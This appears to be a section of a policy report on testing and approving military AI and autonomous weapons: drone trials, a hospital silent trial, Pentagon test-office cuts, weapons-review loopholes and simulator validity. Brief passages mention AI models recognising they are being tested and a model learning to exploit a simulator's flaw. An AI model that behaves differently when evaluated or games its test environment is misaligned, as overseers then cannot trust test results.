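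The fault seems to have been in ordinary control software, not a learned model, but the mishap still shows how staged trials limit harm. The aircraft came down at the company's own airport, before it had carried any weapon. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026) reports that Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response supported the choice to accept "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". The Air Force would rather lose an aircraft in a trial than in a battle. Having two suppliers also made it easier to pause, because an Air Force unit kept flying the other supplier's YFQ-44A during the week that General Atomics stopped.

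In December 2026, two aircraft of each type flew to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes an officer who expects the exercise to teach pilots how far to trust the drones and whether the radios and buttons work. But the Air Force had already ordered both types into production by the time it announced the YFQ-42A's missile shot, as *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports. The staged trials therefore affect when the drones enter combat more than when the Air Force buys them. If the exercise reveals a serious flaw, the software may be easy to correct, but changing the airframe would be expensive.

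### Shadow mode in a hospital

Shadow mode falls between simulation and live operation because the inputs are real but nobody acts on the outputs. In medicine, this is called a silent trial. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys are obstructed, meaning that the child will need surgery. Most such swelling goes away without surgery, but doctors may order painful tests to find out whether it will. The team trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. On scans held back from the same collection, it had an AUC of 0.90. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly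 chosen unobstructed one, so guessing would give 0.50.

From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on 523 scans from new clinic visits. Doctors treated the children as usual and did not see the predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model marked every kidney as obstructed, including all 387 that were not.

The new patients were younger than the old ones, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main cause was the file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the clinic's new images were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans, in which the AUC was about 0.91.

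This result supports staging, because a model that looked good in the laboratory was useless in the clinic, and the hospital learned this without harming a child. It also supports part of the case for live operations, because only real inputs revealed the problem, a change of file format that few engineers would think to simulate.

The second trial also shows that shadow mode cannot measure how doctors would respond to a model's flags, because they never see them. The image-only version of the model flagged 99% of the 75 obstructed kidneys but also 48% of the 636 unobstructed ones, which makes about 74 correct flags and 305 false ones. Doctors who saw these flags might have operated sooner on the right children, ordered needless tests for the rest, or learned to ignore the model. The trial cannot show that the model's advice would improve on the doctors' judgement either, because the researchers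 counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery.

A separate experiment can fill some of this gap. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a system silently for three months on 884 patient notes, looking for side effects of cancer treatment. They also had 17 research staff review notes with and without its help, in random order. The system cut the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242 and made staff more accurate, effects the silent run could not have measured. An army could similarly test operators with and without a system on recorded or simulated attacks. Learning how the enemy would respond would be harder, since an enemy has no reason to adapt to a module that never steers a drone.

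The length of a silent trial depends partly on how often the outcome occurs, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. If one patient in a thousand has a condition, a clinic that sees 100 patients a week will wait ten weeks, on average, for one case. After the trial, the clinical team decides whether the model performed well enough to use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found no formal guidance for silent trials, which leaves hospitals to set their own standards.

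### Whether staging is too slow for war

The main objection to staging is that a country at war cannot wait for it. The combat-aircraft programmes seem to bear this out:

| Aircraft | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A | Simulated dogfights, August 2020 | First AI flights, December 2022 | 28 months |
| X-62A | First AI flights, December 2022 | Dogfight with a crewed F-16, September 2023 | 9 months |
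| YFQ-44A | First flight tests, October 2025 | Missile shot, July 2026 | 9 months |
| YFQ-42A | First flight, August 2025 | Missile shot, November 2026 | 15 months |

The Air Force expects its first combat drones to be ready for operations towards the end of the decade. If a Ukrainian developer used to updating every three months worked on that timetable, the Russians would have replaced a jammer several times before the developer delivered a countermeasure to it.

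But much of the work in these programmes was building and modifying jet aircraft, which would have taken years anyway. Nobody ran the same programmes without stages, so the dates do not show how much time the stages added. Once the simulators and test aircraft existed, changes were much faster. The X-62A teams altered their software almost daily, and one team took a new type of algorithm from training to live flight within six months, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*. The stages can be even shorter for a small drone. Ukraine's trial of guidance modules, described in the previous section, needed no more than three flights per company to check whether a module could hit a moving vehicle.

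The longer soldiers would take to notice a fault without a test, the longer the test is worth waiting for. Suppose, as before, that a system works with probability *p*, and that each month it saves *b* lives if it works or causes *h* deaths if it doesn't. Waiting *t* months for tests loses *pbt* lives on average, because a working system would sit unused. If the tests reliably catch a fault that soldiers would otherwise take *T* months to notice, they save (1 − *p*)*hT* lives on average. Staging is therefore better when (1 − *p*)*hT* is greater than *pbt*.

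Suppose a system is equally likely to work, saving ten lives a month, or to be faulty, causing five deaths a month. Two weeks of tests are worthwhile if soldiers would need more than four weeks to notice the fault, but a year of tests is worthwhile only if they would need more than two years. If the faulty system would instead cause forty deaths a month, two weeks of tests are worthwhile even if soldiers would notice the fault in four days.

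So the objection is strong against long test programmes for systems whose failures are obvious and do little harm, such as a drone that loses its video link, which the operator notices at once and can report the same day. It is much weaker against short tests of a module that selects targets. Such a module may cause a strike on the wrong vehicle several kilometres behind enemy lines, where the attacking side cannot inspect the wreck, and the army may keep using the module for months without learning of the mistake.

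## The case for independent approval before use

In staged testing, someone must decide at each step whether the results are good enough to continue. In a weapons programme, that person usually works for the manufacturer or the officials buying the weapon. Supporters of independent approval argue that neither should decide alone, because both gain from an optimistic answer and other people suffer if it is wrong.

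### Why the developer and the buyer should not decide alone

A test result can overstate a system's performance without anyone lying. Suppose the vehicle-recognition module guides a drone to the right target on 70% of flights. Its manufacturer runs ten trials of 20 flights each and publishes the best one. The chance that at least one trial will show 17 or more hits is 68%, and the manufacturer could then advertise a hit rate of 85% or better. A tester who saw all 200 flights would estimate a rate close to 70%.

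The buyer has some reason to catch this, since a ministry that pays for a bad drone wastes its money. But the officials running the purchase often want good news too. They may have fought for the programme's budget, and their superiors want the programme delivered on time. Another 200 flights would also worsen the monthly speed figures that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires of its leading AI projects.

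Soldiers can check a drone themselves by flying it a few times, but that reveals only common faults. Civilians beneath it cannot check it at all and may not know it is there.

Competition adds to the pressure. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, ran the Pentagon's first AI centre from 2018 to 2020. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he called it "risky" to argue that the United States will lose to China unless it fields AI as fast as possible, because soldiers will then discover in battle that systems "don't work as intended". Shanahan wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but his *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* (2025) proposes a rule of "no first use in combat", under which the military would try every advanced AI system in training, experiments and exercises before taking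 it to war.

He gave the warning at the launch of *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by Josh Wallin for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. At the same event, Wallin said that when DARPA moved its dogfighting AI from simulation to a real aircraft, many of the new manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation led the safety pilots to switch the AI off. The episode shows that developers can count as a success something that a person with different responsibilities would stop. It does not prove that the judge must come from outside the programme, because the safety pilots belonged to it.

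Wallin's report mostly recommends ways to make testing earlier and quicker, such as giving testers and contractors the same validated simulators, and does not propose a new veto. One recommendation would help independent testers directly by requiring suppliers by contract to disclose which parts of a system use AI. Without that disclosure, testers may examine a weapon without knowing that it contains a learned model.

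Two former directors of the Pentagon test office, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), argue for independent testing in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They write that independent trials have repeatedly exposed critical flaws that others missed, though they give no examples and have an interest in the office's reputation. They also argue that cutting tests can slow the adoption of new weapons, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits nobody has measured. If they are right, a credible approval can increase the number of lives a module saves each month by giving soldiers enough trust in it to use it.

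Other critics worry about who sets the standard. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that arms-race reasoning weakens long-established safety-engineering principles under which many AI systems would be unfit for military use. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research organisation AI Now Institute, objects that AI companies' push into the military leaves life-or-death decisions to "those with little public accountability".

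### Three existing checks

| Check | What triggers it | Who decides | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test office | A major US weapons programme, or another that the office oversees | The Director, who is independent of weapons buyers | An inadequate test plan, and full production until the Director has reported |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | A US weapon that can select and attack targets by itself, with exceptions | Three senior Pentagon officials | Formal development, and later operational use |
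| Legal review under Article 36 | A new weapon in a state bound by the treaty | The state itself | Adoption of a weapon, or uses of it, that international law prohibits |

None of these fully matches what supporters of independent approval want. The Pentagon test office is independent of the buyer but cannot forbid soldiers to use a weapon. The senior review can forbid it, but one of its members is the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer.

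### What the Pentagon test office can do

Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

The armed services carry out most operational tests themselves. The Director approves the test plans for major programmes and others on the office's oversight list, and then evaluates the results. If the Army planned to test the vehicle module only in clear weather against parked tanks, the Director could reject the plan. Another federal law, Title 10 § 4171, bars a major programme from going beyond low-rate production until operational testing is complete and the Director has reported on it.

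But the report is advisory, so the Secretary of Defense can buy a weapon that the Director has judged ineffective, and can send early examples into combat before the tests are over. The office's influence therefore depends heavily on who reads its findings. DOT&E still produced its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, but by 31 July all its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Warren and Norcross point out that the law requires the Director to send Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report. The words they quote don't require publication, so their demand for public reports rests more on what Congress intended and on 40 years of practice.

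### The cuts and the 2026 audit

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut any function that was redundant or not required by law, and to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, DefenseScoop reported. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing*, released on 30 June 2026.

| Measure | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
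|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

These staff figures come from the audit's table. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* instead gives 126 posts before the cuts, 106 of them filled. The letter from Warren and Norcross cites the audit for the 126 figure. The table may leave out two directorates the office abolished, one of which handled emerging technologies.

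The oversight list had held between 237 and 266 programmes for four years before it shrank. Some programmes left because testing had finished, or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Even with a shorter list, the remaining staff had more to do. The table's figures give three programmes per authorised post before the cuts and nearly six in June 2025. By January 2026 the ratio was just under four, if the list still held 173 programmes.

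Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some in fields they did not know. One of these fields was electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that an AI-guided drone has to survive. A halt to a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

The office covers few of the Pentagon's fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps to field weapons sooner. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational tests. Autonomous weapons must undergo realistic testing on either route, but without the office's oversight, the service that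 wants the weapon is also the one evaluating the test.

GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not confirm any cases. This is weak reassurance, because an office with fewer testers will also document fewer faults.

Hegseth gave two main reasons for the cuts. He expected to save $300 million a year, and he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Pentagon's ability to field the best systems quickly. In November 2025 he said the wider aim was to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

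Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase goes wrong, and operational risk is the danger to soldiers in the field. Accepting more of the first to reduce the second makes sense if a soldier is worse off without a new weapon than with an imperfect one. It makes less sense as a reason to cut operational testing, which is meant to find faults before they appear in the field. The Air Force officer in the previous section used almost the same words to defend losing a drone in a trial, but that is an argument for more testing.

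The decision may also have been at least partly a reaction to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project, according to unnamed sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025).

Since then, the Pentagon has restored some posts, and by June 2026 the test office was analysing its own staffing and workload. Congress has told the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. It also asked for a report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of passing the 2026 budget, but the office had not delivered the report by May. On 12 August, Warren and Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions, including who had calculated the $300 million saving. GAO asked lawmakers to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programmes, but it made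 no formal recommendations.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior review of weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

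Before the military fields the weapon, the approving officials verify that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the officials refuse approval, the military cannot field the weapon. The Pentagon test office sits on the working group that advises them but has no vote.

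The review does not cover certain defensive weapons that operators supervise, such as those that protect a ship against incoming missiles. It also does not cover unarmed software, even software that recommends targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", but the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

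Semi-autonomous weapons, which are supposed to attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt from senior review. A drone needs that review if it picks one of the vehicle module's boxes itself, but not if it follows a box that an operator picked. The definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do, so a drone that loses the selected tank behind a tree and locks on to a car nobody selected still counts as semi-autonomous. The directive requires testing of semi-autonomous weapons too, but it doesn't require three senior officials to look at the results.

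The meaning of "fielding" leaves another loophole, because the directive distinguishes operational use from "testing, exercises, or experiments". A drone sent to attack a real enemy is in operational use, even if its makers hope to learn from the flight. But an official under pressure could call the flight an experiment and argue that it needed no approval. Hegseth's phrase "continuous field experimentation" makes that argument easier.

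Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, so the public does not know how often officials have refused approval. The Pentagon must, however, report to Congress every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

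The rules may also have changed. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and argued for tighter definitions instead of a new system. A revision could close the gaps described above or widen them. Congress may also write some requirements into law. A Senate panel has approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

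### Legal review under Article 36

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties, including Ukraine, Russia, China and most of NATO. Israel and India have not joined. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and the Pentagon conducts legal reviews under its own policy instead. For weapons that go through the senior review, Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

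Article 36 places the duty of review on states, so a drone manufacturer can leave the review to the army that adopts its product. Each state chooses its own reviewers and procedure and need not publish the result, so the article does little to ensure that the review is independent. The review also covers only legality, and the law does not prohibit a drone merely because it crashes into an empty field on half its flights.

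Lawyers can judge the legality of some weapons from their design. For example, a laser built to blind people permanently is illegal however well it works. But whether the vehicle module is legal depends on how accurately it identifies targets, because the law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often the module confuses the two, and in what conditions.

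Callahan (2025) argues in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* that tests can supply that evidence. He gives the example of a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them, and would test a system on thousands of such ambiguous scenes before relying on it. Callahan has a commercial interest in more testing because he works for Scale AI, which develops AI evaluations. His argument also shows why the source of the data matters, since lawyers who receive only the best of the manufacturer's ten trials could assess an 85% hit rate when the true rate is 70%.

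### Approving software that changes every week

The main objection to independent approval is that its procedures were designed for equipment that changes slowly. Shanahan recalls that the Air Force used to upgrade its software in "blocks" every couple of years, which left time for every stage of testing. He expects that AI updates may come "in hours and days, not months and years".

Suppose engineers finish a new version of the vehicle module every week and approval takes four weeks. If reviewers take one version at a time, they will review only 13 of the year's 52 versions, and each will be a month old when soldiers receive it. That delay may be tolerable if the enemy changes its jammers every three months, but a six-month delay would not be. Shanahan warns that an AI system that isn't updated can become worse than no system at all.

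Pentagon officials use the same argument against slow approvals. In October 2026 a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

Independent reviewers can also be too cautious. Everyone can trace the decision to them if they approve a module that then hits a bus, but nobody can say for certain which soldiers died because they held back a module that would have saved a platoon. An approving body therefore needs to answer for its delays as well as its mistakes, for example by publishing how long its decisions take.

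Reviewing fewer systems is one way to save time. Wallin worries that the Pentagon will get "bogged down in process" if it treats everything containing AI alike, and says that a personnel system needs very different tests from a weapon. Reviewers could leave the personnel system to its users and spend their time on software that can kill people.

For dangerous systems, reviewers could approve limits of use instead of a particular version. Shanahan wants the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 to define each weapon's operating envelope, the conditions in which it may be used. BABL AI's *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (2023) similarly recommends gradual fielding within clearly defined envelopes. Reviewers might approve the vehicle module for daylight attacks on armoured vehicles in areas that civilians have left. Engineers could then retrain it on a new camouflage pattern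 without asking again, but would need new approval before using it at night or against trucks.

The Pentagon has already adopted part of this idea. Under Directive 3000.09, a modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. The reviews are secret, so it is hard to know how well this works. People can also disagree about what counts as "substantially", and retraining can make a learned model worse at tasks well within the scope of its approval.

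Each update needs a test, even if it does not need a new decision. Continuous testing combines automated regression tests with monitoring in use. An independent body could own the test images and set the pass mark, and a version that passed could go to soldiers the same day. When a weapon changes after its first operational tests, the directive requires further testing, with automated tools where feasible, to check that the changes have not weakened critical safety features.

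Frequent updates increase the risk that a serious fault will get past testing. Suppose one update in five contains a serious fault and the automated tests catch 95% of those. Each weekly update then has a 1% chance of introducing an undetected fault, and the chance of at least one over a year is 41%. Soldiers therefore still need a quick way to return to the previous version.

Developers have tried continuous testing in some programmes, such as the X-62A, and Schmidt and Guertin report that the Navy has updated combat software on ships during a deployment. These cases show that fast updates are possible, but they don't show that an independent body can approve updates at that speed. GAO found in December 2025 that Pentagon policy partly supported repeated testing for software programmes but largely did not support it for major and fast-track weapons, which account for most of the spending.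 By August 2026 the Pentagon had acted on none of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to Warren and Norcross. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* adds that the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable AI safety benchmarks.

Shanahan has also suggested training people inside combat units to test AI, since a unit at war cannot send every update back to a central laboratory. The Air Force's test pilot school has held its first course on testing AI, but Shanahan raised unit-level testers only as an idea to consider. A tester in the unit could check an update within hours, but will find it hard to refuse approval if their superior is the commander who wants to use the drone that night.

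## How far a simulation can be trusted

Staged testing and independent approval both depend on simulation, because no range crew can fly 100,000 approaches for each new version of a module. If the simulator is wrong, a developer may move a bad module to the next stage, and a reviewer may approve it based on the same misleading results. The developer and the reviewer both need to know how large the reality gap is and whether they can correct for it.

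### Where the reality gap comes from

Some of the gap between simulation and reality comes from sensors. A simulated camera image contains only the effects that programmers included. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers of driverless cars find lighting, shadows and reflections expensive or difficult to reproduce. An image can look right to a person and still mislead a learned model. The vehicle-recognition module might find tanks easily in simulation because simulated armour is never covered in wet dust.

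Simulated physics is also approximate. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) sent identical commands to a small real vehicle and its simulated copy. The simulated vehicle travelled 30% further. Its turning radius was 45% too small on left turns but only 14% too small on right turns, perhaps because engineers had calibrated the simulator on right turns. Such errors can grow during a run, because a vehicle in the wrong place receives a different next image and steers differently.

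Timing adds to the gap when the simulated system runs on a faster or slower computer than the real one.

People are harder to model than machines. In a simulation built from recorded traffic, a bus follows its recorded route however close the drone comes, even though a real driver might brake or swerve. Programmers can write rules for how the driver reacts, but the test results then depend on those rules.

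An enemy also reacts, and has a reason to make the simulation inaccurate. Ordinary drivers change their habits slowly, so measurements of their behaviour stay useful for years. A tank crew that learns what the module looks for may change the tank's outline within days, so the gap between simulation and reality grows after engineers have measured it. General-purpose AI models can add another gap by recognising that they are being tested, which a later section covers.

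### False confidence and false alarms

A simulator can pass a system that would fail in real use, or fail one that would succeed. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm.

The 2025 experiment with the small vehicle produced both. The researchers tested two driving systems indoors. One was a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands. The other was modular, with separate software for detecting obstacles with a depth sensor, planning a path and following it. On an easy course, both systems succeeded every time in simulation and in reality. The results diverged when the researchers placed obstacles on and just after a bend, or moved the vehicle to an unfamiliar room:

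| Driving system | Setting | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | False alarm |
| Modular system | Obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | False confidence |
| Camera network | Unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | False confidence |

On the same course, the simulator underrated one system and overrated the other. A stricter pass mark would not have solved this because it would not have prevented the false alarm.

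To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight real runs. The failures had therefore come from its perception, and the simulated sensor had made obstacles too easy to detect. The researchers also tried mixed reality, in which the real vehicle drives with its real sensors while a computer adds virtual obstacles to the sensor data. This reproduced the real number of failures in all three rows of the table. Drone developers could do something similar by inserting virtual vehicles into the live camera feed of a real aircraft. The runs were few and the vehicle was small, so the experiment shows that both errors occur but not how often.

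An older trial, described in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), used a full-size car. The researchers first simulated 1,294 versions of one scene, in which a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. The car came too close in 2% of them. The researchers then chose seven versions and ran them 23 times in total on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian. The simulator had predicted that eight of these runs would be unsafe, and five were, including one in which the car hit the dummy. It had predicted that the other 15 would be safe, and 14 were. The remaining run was a near miss, in which the centres of the car and the dummy came within 1.94 metres of each other, rather than the 5.85 metres the simulator had predicted.

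The simulator's individual predictions were unreliable, but it was useful for choosing which versions to try on the track, and this saved a lot of work. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs. At that rate, running every version once would have taken more than 50 half-days.

The two errors do different harm. A false alarm makes engineers look for a fault that does not exist and may delay a module that soldiers could use. False confidence brings a faulty module closer to use, where it could kill people. If a developer reports only that simulation and reality agreed in 84% of trials, readers cannot tell how many of the other 16% were false alarms and how many were cases of false confidence.

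### Valid for a stated purpose

A simulator is validated only for a stated purpose, and practitioners judge simulators the same way. Song and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving, from nine companies in six countries. The interviewees thought a simulator could be good enough for testing how a car plans and steers but unsuitable for testing its perception or the timing of its hardware.

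The interviewees were less sure how to decide when they had tested enough. They combined formal requirements, measurements and their own engineering judgement, and some said time and resources limited how much they tested. None reported a generally effective way to define "safe enough". The researchers knew or had worked with seven of the nine interviewees, or with their companies, and did not inspect any company's test records. The interviews therefore show how some experienced testers think, but not how common their practices are.

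For their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched a large database of scientific literature in May 2026. They found 4,195 publications and kept 235 peer-reviewed studies that measured the gap between simulation and reality in tests of automated driving or tried to reduce it. Of these, 179 tried to reduce the gap. The most common subjects were the realism of traffic and test scenarios (109 studies) and perception (105).

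The survey found 132 studies that compared simulation directly with a matching real case, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only three measured sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes together. Making a simulator more realistic does not necessarily make its results more accurate. Sharper images may not change how a car behaves, but a small timing error may determine whether it brakes soon enough. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart by measuring image quality alone. The survey counts studies without pooling their results, so it gives no overall error rate for simulators.

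Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that how much the gap matters depends on the decision that the simulation is meant to support. They distinguish four uses:

- **Finding failures.** The simulator needs only to suggest cases worth trying on a range, where engineers can discard the false alarms.
- **Comparing versions.** If a simulator overrates two versions of the module by 16 points each, it still ranks them correctly. The ranking goes wrong if one version has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator.
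- **Giving a pass or fail.** Errors matter most near the pass mark, where a small one can change the verdict.
- **Estimating risk in use.** The simulated conditions must also occur as often as they do in real life. A set of scenarios chosen because they are dangerous says little about how many accidents to expect.

Official schemes already apply such limits. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests, but its procedure lets the simulated car perceive its surroundings perfectly. According to the survey, a good result under this procedure does not show that the car's perception is reliable.

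Testers who use several simulators still need real measurements, because the simulators may share the same mistake. If none of them models wet dust, they can all wrongly predict that the module will recognise a dusty tank.

### Models of an enemy's weapons

Car makers can measure the drivers and pedestrians they need to model, but military engineers need models of weapons that a rival hides. According to *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of the fiscal 2025 report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), rival powers are developing weapons faster than the United States is developing validated, detailed models.

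The office gives an example from electronic warfare at sea, which includes jamming or deceiving the radars that guide missiles towards ships. Recent programmes had only two threat models that US intelligence agencies had validated for their operational tests. A jammer that defeats both may still fail against a third missile that uses its radar differently. More runs with the same two models would make the results for those threats more precise but provide almost no evidence about others.

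Live ranges cannot fill the gap, because they have serious limits of their own:

- **Airspace.** Modern weapons, both American and foreign, can reach well beyond the space available on open-air ranges.
- **Radio signals.** Ranges have too few transmitters, of too few types, to recreate the crowded signals of a modern battle.
- **Targets.** The Navy lacks a mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine, and its supersonic target drone cannot yet copy the evasive manoeuvres of some anti-ship missiles. The Army has no fighter aircraft of its own to play the enemy when it tests air defences.
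- **Safety, security and cost.** Some weapons are too dangerous to use freely on a range, some methods are too secret to show in the open, and some trials are too expensive to repeat.

The test office judged a new electronic-warfare system for the F-15 fighter effective in the environment where it was tested. But range limitations kept testers from fully exploring its performance, and the office called its full capability "unknown in modern combat environments", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective’*.

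The Pentagon most needs simulations where they are hardest to validate. If no test range can hold a long-range missile battle, engineers have to simulate one, but they cannot stage the battle to check the simulation. They can check parts of it, such as one missile's flight or one radar's signal, but have to assume that the parts interact as the simulator predicts. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, lists the need for an adequate set of accredited simulations, with limits that testers understand and document, among the missile-defence system's top five challenges. It says the five have not changed since the previous year. Funding for one planned simulation of the whole system ended in fiscal 2024.

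DOT&E wants investment in both ranges and models, including a simulated range where developers of autonomous systems could test software and real hardware in realistic conditions.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Where real trials are possible, a few can correct the results of a large simulation. Suppose the vehicle-recognition module succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated attacks. With so many runs, the error from chance is less than one percentage point, so the result looks precise. But more runs cannot remove an error that occurs in every run of the simulator.

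The engineers therefore fly 50 real trials on a range, chosen at random from the same mix of conditions. They match each one with a simulated attack that has the same target, weather and approach. The results are:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated success** | 32 | 8 |
| **Simulated failure** | 0 | 10 |

The simulator matches the real result in 42 of 50 cases and wrongly predicts success in the other eight, or 16%. The engineers therefore subtract 16 points from 80% and get 64%.

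To write this as a formula, let *s* be 1 for a simulated success and 0 for a simulated failure, and let *r* be the same for the real trials. With *N* simulated attacks and *n* matched pairs:

corrected rate = (average of *s* over the *N* attacks) + (average of *r* − *s* over the *n* pairs)

= 0.80 − 8/50 = 0.64

The 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √[variance of (*r* − *s*)/*n* + variance of *s*/*N*]

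= 1.96 × √[0.1344/50 + 0.16/10,000] ≈ 0.10

The corrected success rate is therefore 64%, give or take 10 points. In the 50 real trials alone, 32 attacks succeeded, which also gives 64% but with a margin of about 13 points. Without the simulator, the engineers would need about 85 real trials to reduce the margin to 10 points. Another million simulated attacks would hardly reduce it further, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

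The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. If it had wrongly predicted 14 successes and six failures, the net correction would still be 16 points, but the margin of error would be about 17 points, wider than without the simulator. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by multiplying the simulated results by a weight estimated from the pairs. If the simulator predicts poorly, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the real trials.

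In a test on real driving data, the simulated and real values of a car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections had a correlation of 0.995, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. With 138 matched cases and 781 additional simulations, the method's estimate was as precise as one from 807 real cases alone. The method gave almost no benefit for a four-legged robot, whose simulated and real errors in following speed commands had a correlation of only 0.07.

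*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other objects. Simulation saved more than 20% of the real trials when the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59, and more than 25% when it was 0.72. It saved none when the correlation was close to zero. The engineers needed real trials to measure the correlation, so a developer cannot know in advance how many trials a simulator will save.

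### When the correction stops working

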